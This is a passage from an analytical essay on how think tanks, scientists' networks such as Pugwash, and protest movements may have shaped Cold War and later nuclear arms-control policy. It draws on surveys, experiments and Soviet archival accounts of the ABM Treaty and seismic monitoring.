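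Another explanation is that the Council was good at anticipating policy, or simply agreed with the people making it. Ronald Reagan alone appointed 31 Council members on taking office. The researchers treated previous work in a federal agency as a particularly important sign that someone was a senior figure, so they were likely to pick people who knew what the government was planning and might well rejoin it. Some of the statements they graded came before the survey question, which helps with the order of events, but an early statement may still reflect what a former colleague in the State Department has said informally. The researchers use "wins" only as shorthand for a match between preference and outcome, not as a causal claim.

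The results for particular subjects don't settle whether the Council influenced policy. On 46 trade issues, the government did what the Council favoured 82.6 per cent of the time, but business lobbies were on the same side and campaigned hard. On 42 questions about Central America, where the Council took strongly anti-communist positions, its preferences prevailed 59.5 per cent of the time with little support from the public. The Council may have influenced those decisions, but President Reagan was also strongly anti-communist and hardly needed persuading. A better test would be to look for cases in which the Council changed its mind before the government did, or opposed a sitting president and got its way.

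Officials can also influence experts. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about military affairs, describes research on why presidents recruit think tanks as surrogates to promote ambitious foreign policies and what the think tanks gain. If a think tank published an article supporting a policy shortly before Congress approved it, a historian might credit the think tank with persuading Congress, unaware that the White House had asked for its help.

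The result for interest groups is weak evidence about arms-control campaigns. Gilens and Page took their groups mainly from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, and added others from the industries that spent most on lobbying. The mass-membership groups included the National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union. A small organisation that worked only on nuclear weapons would have been unlikely to be listed. The listed groups seldom took part in foreign policy, and the average mass-membership group took a position on only 18 of the 295 issues. The researchers also divided their questions into seven subjects, none of which was nuclear weapons. The closest was relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe during the Cold War, with 28 questions, on which the Council's preferences prevailed about as often as on Central America.

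### Who gets close to power

If think tanks employ people who already think as officials do, the two groups will often agree without either persuading the other. Abrahms and Hanania (2022) provide some evidence for this in *What Do Think Tanks Think?* Between October 2018 and January 2019, they sent a survey to 868 professors of international relations and 823 analysts at twenty leading think tanks, including Brookings, the Heritage Foundation and the RAND Corporation. The survey included a standard scale of "militant internationalism", which measures how willing someone is to see the United States use force abroad.

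Think-tank staff scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than professors on hawkishness. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average think-tank analyst is more hawkish than about two-thirds of professors. Professors are further to the left, which explains part of the gap, and it shrinks to 0.27 standard deviations when the comparison allows for ideology. Possible war against Iran had the support of 35.6 per cent of think-tank staff and 13.7 per cent of professors. Far fewer in either group would have supported striking North Korea for refusing to give up its nuclear weapons, at 13.7 per cent of think-tank staff and 4.6 per cent of professors.

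Abrahms and Hanania think that hawks seek out jobs near power because they care more about influencing policy. On average, think-tank staff rated the importance of their ideas influencing policy at 4.0 on a five-point scale, while professors rated it at 2.8. Professors who had worked for the federal government were also more hawkish than those who had not, by more than half a standard deviation. Younger think-tank staff were no less hawkish than older ones, which counts against the idea that the job gradually changes people's views.

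The evidence that hawks choose these jobs, rather than employers choosing hawks, is weaker. Abrahms and Hanania found little sign that think tanks hire hawks because they seem to know more, since neither language skills nor a doctorate predicted hawkishness. But those tests would not detect whether a think tank prefers hawks because it likes their opinions or expects officials to like them. Abrahms and Hanania allow for something similar when they suggest that hawks may apply because they know that powerful institutions are more likely to hire them. They also report that think tanks farther from Capitol Hill are less hawkish. The estimate for whole institutions could easily be due to chance, although the link with distance was statistically significant among individual analysts.

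Whichever way the selection works, it makes a think tank's record harder to interpret, especially when its analysts become officials. The French research institute Ifri (2025) reports that American think tanks hostile to the liberal international order supplied many members of the second Trump administration, and that some older institutes have begun to question their own non-partisan tradition. Moving into government is a form of influence, perhaps the strongest a think tank has, but it is difficult to credit to the institution because the president may have appointed these people for views they held before the think tank hired them.

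### Pressure to sound tougher

People who advise the government may also say things they only half believe. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) studied whether this happens in Washington's debate on China. They emailed 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and other non-governmental organisations in 2023 and received 495 usable responses, a rate of 6.3 per cent. They also interviewed 55 foreign-policy professionals, most with experience of China policy.

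The last part of the survey asked people if anyone had ever put pressure on them, or on someone they worked with, to take a particular line on China. About 22 per cent said yes. Of the 75 people who described what had happened, 60 reported pressure to be more hawkish or critical. In the quarter of the sample with the least confrontational opinions, 34 per cent reported pressure, compared with 16 per cent in the most confrontational quarter. The overall figure probably overstates personal experience, because the question included colleagues and one well-known incident in an office could produce several yeses.

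Cerny and Truex built an experiment into the same survey. They told half the respondents that their answers were anonymous and asked the other half to type in their names, which only the researchers would see. If people were hiding moderate opinions, those who gave their names should have sounded tougher on China. Across the whole sample, the two groups barely differed. But among people who reported pressure, those who gave their names were more inclined to call China an enemy and to support rapid containment, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

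The result for the pressured group needs some caution. Cerny and Truex had planned to look for an effect among junior staff and did not find one. They looked at the pressured group separately in what they call an exploratory analysis. They asked about pressure only after the experiment, so typing in a name could have affected who reported it. Some people also left the survey when they had to identify themselves, and those who left tended to view China more favourably. Cerny and Truex argue that these departures should have made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

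In the interviews, few people described outright censorship by a boss. More often, they described presenting a moderate proposal in the language of threat so that officials would take it seriously, which Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring". Suppose an analyst who wants talks with Beijing on military AI argues for them as a way to slow China down. If the talks then take place, it may be unclear whether she persuaded the government to cooperate with China or the government persuaded her to talk about competition. Many interviewees also thought careers were at stake. Those who hoped to serve in government said they had to choose their words more carefully than those who had given up on it.

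Private opinion was more varied than this suggests. In the anonymous group, after weighting to correct for the small number of Republicans, 34 per cent agreed that American security depended on rapidly containing China and 43 per cent disagreed. About 78 per cent thought the government should cooperate with China on issues of shared concern. The title of an article by Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, likewise refers to "diverging" American views on competition with China. Cerny and Truex suspect that foreign-policy professionals overestimate how many of their colleagues favour confrontation, because the moderates keep quiet. If so, an organisation that brings these professionals together in private might influence policy by letting moderates discover that others agree with them. Organisers of unofficial talks hope for this, among other things, and the survey gives some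 reason to think there is an audience for such talks.

### What officials read and who pays for it

Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed current and former senior national-security officials about their use of academic work. They concluded that the officials did follow academic work on national security and wanted its knowledge of particular subjects, but had little use for its more technical methods. Abrahms and Hanania cite Avey and Desch, among others, for the stronger claim that policymakers tend to ignore scholarship and rely on op-eds and policy papers, which mostly come from think tanks.

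Such surveys can help an organisation decide what to write, but they are poor evidence of influence. An official may read a publication every morning and reject its advice. Officials may also give a flattering account of their reading, or forget where an idea came from. An official who learned a study's main point from an assistant's memo could truthfully tell a pollster that he had never heard of the study.

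Kjølv Égeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied an earlier stage, when donors decide which nuclear research to pay for. They examined think tanks' funding and interviewed people who work in the field, and concluded that money from parties with a stake in nuclear weapons limits analysts' intellectual freedom. Responsible Statecraft (2023) reported their advice that journalists and scholars treat institutes that accept large donations from vested interests as "communications or public relations operations".

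Donors can have this effect in several ways. A donor may object to a draft. Analysts may also avoid a subject because they expect an objection, which leaves no dispute to record. Donors may not even need to change what anyone writes. If they fund institutes that already agree with them, those institutes can hire more staff and publish more, while critics of nuclear deterrence struggle to find jobs. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less military foreign policy, calls this "perspective filtering".

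Egeland and Pelopidas' advice goes further than interview evidence can support. Interviews can show that funders' interests affect some research, but not what share of it, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. An analyst at an institute that takes money from a missile manufacturer may support the missile because she has thought about it and concluded that it is needed. The same suspicion would apply to research funded by anti-nuclear foundations. Readers should know who paid for a study, but they still have to look at its argument.

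The American government has given think tanks at least $1.49 billion directly since 2019, according to the Quincy Institute. Of that, $1.4 billion went to RAND, which works directly for the government. When the Pentagon follows advice it commissioned from RAND, it is hard to tell how much of the influence came from outside, because the Pentagon chose the question and could have asked someone else if it had expected an answer it would dislike.

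One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees described a "vicious circle" in which private funders first want to know whether an organisation can influence policy. The organisations that can show this are those with good connections to policymakers, and analysts who criticise both parties are less likely to look influential. Funders who want results may therefore end up paying for advice that officials already like. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, has published advice that instead recommends supporting analysts who ask important questions, wherever they work, and being willing to question the assumptions behind failed policies.

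### Experiments on voters and legislators

Experiments are better than surveys at showing that a message changed people's minds, because researchers choose at random who receives it. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons used an experiment to study American opinion on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty bans the weapons for states that join it, and the United States opposes it. The researchers gave members of the public different information about the treaty, including arguments about its merits and cues about other people's views. Arguments against the treaty reduced support for it.

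Campaigners often point to polls that show public support for disarmament. The experiment suggests that some people may drop this support when they hear the government's case. But respondents in such an experiment usually read a message once, by themselves, and answer straight away. In a real campaign they would hear both sides many times or, more likely, pay no attention to either. The experiment therefore supports the claim that arguments can change opinion on the treaty, but it cannot show how long the change would last or whether it would affect how anyone votes.

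Far fewer experiments have studied people with power. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a hypothetical military crisis and gave them different information about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when they heard that the public favoured it, and they thought that defying the public would hurt them politically. This is some of the best evidence that public opinion can affect politicians' choices on security, because the researchers controlled what each legislator heard.

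This finding probably applies better to wars than to nuclear doctrine. Voters notice when their country goes to war, and politicians know this. Hardly any voter knows whether the United States plans to launch missiles on warning of an attack, so a president who changes or refuses to change the plan has little reason to expect punishment at the next election. The legislators were also answering a questionnaire about an imaginary crisis, with no party leader, defence ministry or ally to satisfy.

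Survey evidence suggests that American officials can disagree with the public for decades. Page and Jacobs compared the two groups' answers to 1,153 identical questions in the Chicago surveys. On 73 per cent of them, the share supporting a given position differed by at least 10 percentage points. On 26 per cent, most officials took one side and most of the public took the other. The gaps did not tend to narrow between 1974 and 2002. For example, most Americans wanted a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests and a ban on landmines, but their government adopted neither.

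A campaign that raises support for a test ban from 65 to 70 per cent therefore does little to change the political situation. Officials willing to ignore 65 per cent can also ignore 70. The people who changed their minds may care little about the subject, or live in states whose senators already agree with them. Even if the campaign persuades the president, 34 senators can block a treaty that most of their colleagues and most voters support. Policy can also change without a shift in public opinion, as seems to have happened with the Biden–Xi statement, which followed no large public campaign.

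A randomised experiment would test outsiders' influence on policy more directly, but it would be impractical. Researchers would give a briefing on launch procedures to half the relevant officials, chosen at random, and see which of them changed the procedures. Only a handful of people can make such a change, and they talk to one another, so the officials without the briefing would soon hear about it. They also make these decisions rarely and often in secret, so a researcher might wait ten years for a single result and be denied access to it.

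## What the archives show about scientists and the superpowers

Secrecy usually keeps researchers from seeing how nuclear decisions are made, but some of that secrecy ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. The American political scientist Matthew Evangelista read files of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee in Moscow, and interviewed activists and policymakers from both sides. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999) he concluded that private networks of scientists and doctors had at times been crucial to Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

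Internal records are especially useful here because Soviet public statements were misleading. In March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador in Washington to explore limits on missile defences, yet Soviet leaders were still rejecting such limits in public in June 1967. Anyone relying on speeches would date the change too late and might credit the wrong people. Internal files can show when officials took up an idea, who brought it to them and how they debated it.

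Evangelista cites one such file in *The paradox of state strength* (1995). In January 1960 the physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote to a Soviet colleague proposing that scientists meet in Geneva to help settle technical disputes in the official talks on a nuclear test ban. His letter is among the papers for a meeting of the Central Committee's Secretariat on 23 February, along with a request from the president of the Soviet Academy to send a delegation. The file shows that a private scientist's proposal could reach the top of the Party in about seven weeks, but not that it influenced policy.

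The archives also have large gaps. Evangelista said they held less than one might hope, in a conversation that Spencer (1994) wrote up in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but mostly with the memories of people who are proud of what they did.

### Pugwash and the smaller groups

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957, when 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. A manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had inspired the meeting, and the Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

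Participants were supposed to speak as individuals, but neither superpower's delegation was fully independent. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend and watched what they said. Some Americans kept in close touch with the White House, partly to show their Soviet counterparts that they were worth talking to. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) also describes the State Department forbidding members of an official advisory board to hold separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash in the early 1960s.

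Separate talks took place anyway. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired a smaller group that became known as the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group. Participants included Henry Kissinger and, on the Soviet side, Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Academy and leader of the Soviet Pugwash delegation. As with Chinese state institutes today, official connections gave the Soviet scientists a way to pass on arguments but made it hard for the Americans to tell whether the scientists were giving their own opinions.

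### The case against missile defence

By the early 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had intercepted a ballistic missile in a test in 1961 and was starting to build a defensive system around Moscow. Several American scientists who had worked on missile defence for their government concluded that both countries would be safer without such systems.

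Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, summarises the reasoning in *Woods Hole; working on classified problems*. He thought that an attacker had too many ways of getting past a defence for it to protect a city. But military planners on the other side would still worry that it might weaken their retaliation, so they would build more missiles. Defences would also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can shoot down 100. In a full attack, 900 warheads would still get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys all but 120, the same defence might stop most of the retaliation. This gives the rival a reason to strike first and the other country a reason to fear that it will.

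Gell-Mann took this argument to a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964 with two colleagues, Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House, and Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They showed their paper to the Soviet delegation first. Gell-Mann recalls in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that Millionshchikov told them at breakfast the next morning that it was "completely crazy", because people in Moscow expected Soviet science to protect them from American missiles.

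Jeremy Stone, a young American mathematician, had a similar reception that year. In a 1963 paper, he had argued that the Soviet Union should not build missile defences because the United States would then build them too. In Spencer's (1995) interview, *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*, he recalled that when he presented the paper to Doty's group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a Soviet general called it an ultimatum and threatened to walk out.

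A few months after the conference in India, Gell-Mann was at a physics meeting in Dubna, near Moscow, when Millionshchikov came looking for him in the cafeteria. In *Millionshchikov's message to me*, Gell-Mann says Millionshchikov asked him whether he remembered the paper, said "it's not so crazy" and went back to Moscow. Millionshchikov had no other apparent business at the meeting.

It is less clear whether Millionshchikov had changed his mind or only what he was willing to say. Stone believed that the leading Soviet scientists had understood the argument at once and kept to the official line until it was safer to depart from it. If so, the message at Dubna was mainly news about opinion in Moscow. Spencer told Stone that Rotblat could date Millionshchikov's change of position and credited Pugwash with it. Stone answered that the date did not prove who had caused the change.

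### From the Foreign Ministry to the treaty

In a memoir, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) describes how his superior at the Foreign Ministry responded to American proposals on missile defence. From early 1964, American officials and scientists were suggesting to various Soviet contacts that both countries give up missile defences. Kirill Novikov, who headed the ministry's division for international organisations, already thought that an effective defence of the whole country was practically impossible and that trying to build one would provoke the Americans into adding missiles. He told Timerbaev to collect all these approaches, including those made to Soviet scholars in Pugwash.

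By late 1965 or early 1966, Timerbaev had a thick enough file to take to Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister. Gromyko crossed out a three-month deadline, then signed a note asking the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, to order a thorough review. Aleksandr Shchukin, a leading advocate of the Soviet defence system, then called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times to ask how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to find out whether an agreement was possible, provided it also covered offensive weapons.

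Few accounts trace a path from a scientists' meeting to a government's decision in such detail. But the scientists' messages were only part of Timerbaev's file, and Novikov, who asked for the file, already agreed with the scientists. The messages probably helped him win an argument inside the government more than they persuaded him.

It is also unclear whether the scientists raised the idea before officials did. Timerbaev dates the first official approach to 16 January 1964, when the director of the American arms-control agency and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara spoke to Dobrynin. The conference in India took place that same month. American officials may, however, have got the idea from scientists. Gell-Mann, in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, recalls that Doty, Kaysen and the chemist George Kistiakowsky spoke to fairly senior officials and that the idea "caught hold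 a little bit in both governments".

Stone meanwhile spent about a month in the Soviet Union every year from 1966 to 1970. He and his wife travelled as tourists at their own expense, and she learned Russian for the trips. He gave lectures, sometimes to well-dressed people who would not give their names, and paid to have one of his papers translated and delivered to influential Russians. One of his arguments was that the United States was richer and could afford to build a better defence. His Soviet contact Vasily Emelyanov, a metallurgist who had once advised Stalin, made a different argument at home. He wrote that American capitalists wanted missile defences because they would make money from them. Influence of this kind is hard to trace, because an official may be persuaded by an argument that the outsider never made.

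American officials were also trying to talk Moscow out of defending its cities, and had been for nearly a year, according to *Defense*, a 1967 article in Time. They had their own reasons for doing so. In *Long Road to Reykjavik*, McNamara recalls that the government expected the defences to spread across the Soviet Union and that Congress wanted an American system in response. He made the argument against such defences in person to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and Kosygin publicly rejected it.

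The two governments agreed in mid-1968 to negotiate, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until late 1969. According to Nazarkin (2021), the Americans then mainly wanted to limit defences, while the Soviet side wanted to limit offensive weapons, in which the United States was far ahead. In May 1971 they finally agreed to focus on a permanent treaty about defences, with some limits on offensive weapons.

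The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a missile base, until a 1974 amendment reduced this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Did the scientists make the difference?

Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) is the most careful check of Evangelista's account of the treaty, which she went through claim by claim. She found strong evidence that American scientists changed some Soviet scientists' views, but only weak evidence that those Soviet scientists then changed government policy. They had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and other senior people, but very little evidence survives of what they said.

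How much the scientists influenced the Soviet decision depends largely on what Soviet leaders believed about the technology when they negotiated. If their technical advisers had all given up on it, the leaders gave up almost nothing by banning a nationwide defence, and they could have signed simply to improve relations with Washington. If some advisers still thought a defence could work, the leaders needed another reason to give it up, and the scientists had supplied one. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely. She also warns that Soviet officials may have used the Americans' strategic arguments because Americans would find them reassuring.

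Nazarkin's description of the opening positions suggests that state interest mattered a great deal, since the Soviet side first sought limits on the weapons in which it was behind. Rani's conclusion is still fairly favourable to the scientists, and it seems about as strong as the evidence can support. She thinks the leaders were already inclined towards an agreement and that respected advisers gave them a further reason to accept this one.

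The scientists themselves claimed more. In September 1972, four months after the signing, Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Soviet Academy's governing board on fifteen years of Pugwash. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, gives his list of agreements that had resulted from Pugwash proposals:

- the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
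- the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles, known as SALT I

Evangelista and colleagues note that Millionshchikov wrote the report to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to claim credit for any treaty Pugwash had discussed. His wording was also more modest than the list. He wrote that governments later examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out agreements, which could be true even if the same treaties would have followed without Pugwash.

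The report is good evidence of Pugwash's standing in Moscow, because Millionshchikov was writing for Soviet colleagues who could check some of his claims, and he evidently thought they would regard foreign scientists' ideas as a benefit to the state. But it is very weak evidence that Pugwash caused any particular treaty. The same caution applies to *Jeremy J. Stone*, the Federation of American Scientists' obituary of the man who led it for decades, which says that he and his colleagues shaped the 1972 treaty "in large part".

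A letter from 1983 gives somewhat better support. In it, a group of Soviet scientists writing to the federation gave American physicists much of the credit for persuading leading Soviet colleagues, in the late 1960s, that missile defences would fail and would speed up the arms race. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) describes the letter, which von Hippel received as the federation's chairman. The credit comes from the side that had changed its mind, but the writers wanted the Americans' help and so had a reason to flatter them.

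### The advice not to copy Star Wars

They wrote because President Ronald Reagan had announced in March 1983 the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences in space that critics called Star Wars. In their letter, they asked whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defence. The federation replied that it had not changed its position, and its leaders went to Moscow in November.

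Soviet leaders now had to decide whether to build something similar. Parts of the Soviet weapons industry had already proposed laser weapons and orbiting interceptors. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had developed powerful lasers, took part in official reviews that found serious weaknesses in these proposals. He also founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists, the group that had written to the Americans. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and longtime critic of missile defence, explained to its members what was wrong with the American designs. For instance, laser stations in orbit would be large and easy to attack, and a defence would struggle to tell real warheads from light decoys.

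In 1984 two of the committee's leaders, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, headed a study that recommended an "asymmetric response", in which the Soviet Union would develop ways to defeat the American system. This would cost much less than copying it. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader the following March, with Velikhov among his advisers, and in a September interview he called missile defence "sheer fantasy". Over the next two years his government phased out most of the Soviet programmes.

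Unusually few people stood between the scientists and the leader in this case, and their names are known. But von Hippel took part in the events, and Velikhov knew enough about lasers to see many of the problems without American help. Cost is also a powerful explanation. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev adopted strategic ideas that suited his domestic programme, which required cheaper military policies. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had produced dozens of complex accounts of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few simple accounts of economic pressure.

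However, a government that is short of money still has to work out which weapons it can safely do without. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on defence for decades while its people had little. The scientists gave Gorbachev a technical reason to think that he could save money on this programme without leaving the country exposed. He probably wanted to hear that advice because money was short, and it helps to explain why he could make the saving.

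Gorbachev still refused to cut offensive missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on Star Wars. In Moscow in April 1985, Stone proposed cutting missiles first. He said that if both sides began the cuts, Americans would lose interest in paying for a defence, and that Moscow could stop cutting if Washington broke the 1972 treaty. Georgy Arbatov, who ran the main Soviet institute on American affairs, told him the idea would cause a fierce fight in Moscow.

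The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov made a related argument after Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. Von Hippel recounts in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* that Sakharov thought Star Wars would never amount to much militarily, so Gorbachev should go ahead with the cuts. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, sent Gorbachev a memo urging him to separate the two issues. Gorbachev did so, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

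Stone told Spencer that he did not think his proposal had led to that treaty, but he did take credit for the Soviet position of 1989. Moscow agreed that year to sign a treaty on long-range missiles without prior assurances on Star Wars, but reserved the right to pull out if the United States broke the 1972 treaty. Stone's proposal, made four years earlier, closely matched that position. Many other people were working on the same problem by then, and Stone conceded that much of what happens in a closed bureaucracy is "quite unknowable".

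### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Unofficial diplomacy over nuclear testing was more public. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop its underground tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it could not be sure of detecting Soviet cheating.

An underground explosion produces seismic waves, as an earthquake does. Opponents of a test ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make the signal 300 times weaker by testing in a huge cavern. If the signal grows in proportion to the size of the explosion, a 30-kiloton test would look like one of 100 tons. Critics of the administration thought this claim was greatly exaggerated. They also pointed out that explosions stand out better from earthquakes at higher frequencies. In 1979, a seismic array in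 Norway had recorded a half-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, some 4,000 kilometres away, during a distant earthquake. The earthquake hid the explosion at low frequencies but not at higher ones.

von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, describe what followed. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov suggested that private organisations set up their own monitoring, since they needed nobody's permission. Von Hippel looked for interested groups in the West, and in May 1986 he and Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy put seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. Velikhov consulted his colleagues and the government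 over a weekend, then signed.

American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. They began with portable instruments on the surface and later put permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. There were eventually three stations around the Soviet site. The American chairman's contacts in the Reagan administration helped the group get permission to send the instruments to the Soviet Union and put stations on federal land in Nevada. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later.

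Their speed mattered, because many members of the Politburo disliked letting foreigners monitor the site when the Americans had offered nothing comparable. After one meeting, Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!"

The seismologists measured background noise and used chemical explosions of known size to find out how well the rock around the test sites carried seismic waves. Such measurements help experts estimate the size of a nuclear test from its signal. The three stations around the Soviet site undermined the assumption that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near a test site, which had been one of the main obstacles to a verified ban. They could not have ruled out a secret test elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

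The project also had a traceable effect in Washington. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide, attended the Moscow workshop and then worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Markey showed his colleagues one of the seismographs, and the House passed the measure in August 1986. The Senate did not support a halt until 1992.

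The administration went on testing because verification was only one of its objections. Its officials also said that Moscow had stopped testing only after fielding a new generation of warheads, while the United States still had to test warheads for its MX and Trident II missiles and an X-ray laser for Star Wars. Better seismometers could not remove either objection. A government that wants new weapons may cite verification as a reason for refusing a test ban and still refuse after scientists solve the verification problem.

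American negotiators rejected limits on nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea, saying that inspectors could not tell them from conventional ones without intrusive checks. In July 1989 Velikhov and Cochran arranged a demonstration on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, where a neutron detector on a helicopter picked up a warhead from up to 70 metres away. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons still contained no verified limit on such missiles, though the two governments separately agreed to a political ceiling of 880 each.

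The seismic project cannot have caused Gorbachev's moratorium, which began two months before the Copenhagen conference. *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams's (2001) review of Evangelista's book, nevertheless describes the moratorium as partly a product of earlier work by scientists and other international groups. That may be right, but Gorbachev also had a Soviet precedent, since Nikita Khrushchev had declared a moratorium in 1958. The outsiders' contribution to the decision to admit foreign monitors is much clearer.

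### Hard to enter, quick to act

Evangelista explains these results by arguing that a secretive, authoritarian state is hard for outsiders to enter, because only a few people have access to the leader. Once the leader is persuaded, however, the state can act quickly, because few institutions can stop him. In an open state like the United States, outsiders can easily reach officials and legislators, but so can their opponents, and many people can block a change. Scholars had assumed that outsiders would have the least influence on security policy in secretive, authoritarian states. *The paradox of state strength* finds that after 1989, as the Soviet system opened up, outside groups could campaign more freely but were less able to get their policies carried out.

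The seismic project fits this pattern. Gorbachev listened to Velikhov, and the Soviet government went from a proposal to working instruments in about two months despite objections in the Politburo. In Washington, the people behind the project persuaded the House within weeks but then waited six years for the Senate. The advice on Star Wars also fits, since Gorbachev ended most of the Soviet programmes within about two years of adopting the scientists' view.

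The 1972 treaty fits the theory much less well. Eight years passed between Millionshchikov's breakfast in India and the signing, and the supporters of missile defence had time to fight back. Evangelista could reply that Brezhnev and his colleagues were not persuaded until late in that period. But without other evidence of when a leader was persuaded, defenders of the theory could explain any delay by saying that he had not been persuaded yet.

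A further difficulty is that Gorbachev himself wanted to end the arms race and chose advisers who agreed with him. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, von Hippel (2021) says that in 1983 he and his American colleagues had never heard of Gorbachev and could only hope that the Soviet scientists they met were influential. With another leader, the same scientists making the same arguments might have achieved very little.

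The United States was not always slow, either. When Khrushchev stopped nuclear testing in 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower joined him within five months. Reagan could have done the same in 1985 without waiting for Congress, but he did not want to. The difference between Moscow and Washington in the 1980s was therefore partly due to their leaders. American institutions mattered most to those who had failed to persuade the president and then had to win over Congress.

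## Protest movements and American nuclear policy

Campaigners who cannot persuade a president can try to turn voters and Congress against his policy. Americans did this on a large scale twice during the Cold War, against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s and for a freeze on both superpowers' arsenals in the early 1980s. A treaty followed each time, the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Some historians credit the protesters, while others think the two governments had their own reasons for signing and that the protests made little difference or even hindered agreement.

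### Comparing years with and without protest

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, joined the freeze protests as a student and later wanted to know whether they had achieved anything. His dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, used comparative case studies. Researchers using this method usually compare the government's decisions in periods with a lot of protest and periods with little. Because other things also differ between the periods, they then use process tracing to look for the steps by which protest may have influenced the president's decisions.

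Knopf described four such routes. Protest can create electoral pressure, but only if politicians fear that the issue will sway voters who might otherwise support them. It can break up prominent people's shared support for a president's policy or change which side has a majority in Congress, but the movement needs allies in Washington who already share some of its goals. In a divided administration, protesters can also supply ideas that some officials find useful in arguments with others. Finally, a foreign government, especially the Soviet one, can bypass the president and appeal directly to the protesters if it has something to offer them.

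The dissertation covered the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Reagan administrations at times when protest was already under way, so it was better suited to showing how protest worked than whether it was necessary. Knopf later added a case on the late 1960s and a statistical analysis of the Cold War. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) reported that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) concluded that movements can put arms control on the agenda and help a president get a treaty through the Senate, but have little influence on what negotiators agree in between.

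The comparison has a serious weakness, because protest does not appear at random. According to Meyer's *How to Save the World*, movements against nuclear weapons tend to grow when military spending rises, arms talks fail or experts disagree over policy. Tension may therefore lead people to protest and separately make a president want to reduce it. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official for arms control in the first Trump administration, makes a similar objection in *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025). He complains that Knopf explains American decisions almost entirely by domestic politics, as if the Soviet threat had nothing to do with them. He also cites a case from Knopf's own book, in which President Lyndon Johnson put strategic arms talks on his agenda in the 1960s, when there was no sizeable protest against nuclear weapons. Protest is therefore not necessary for arms control,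 though it may still make arms control more likely.

Meyer does not trust officials' memoirs to show whether the movement influenced policy, since officials like to keep the credit. He would instead track doctrine, weapons programmes, spending, negotiations and presidential rhetoric over time, and look for changes that are hard to explain without the movement. The result, however, depends on how hard the researcher looks for other explanations.

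### Fallout and the test ban

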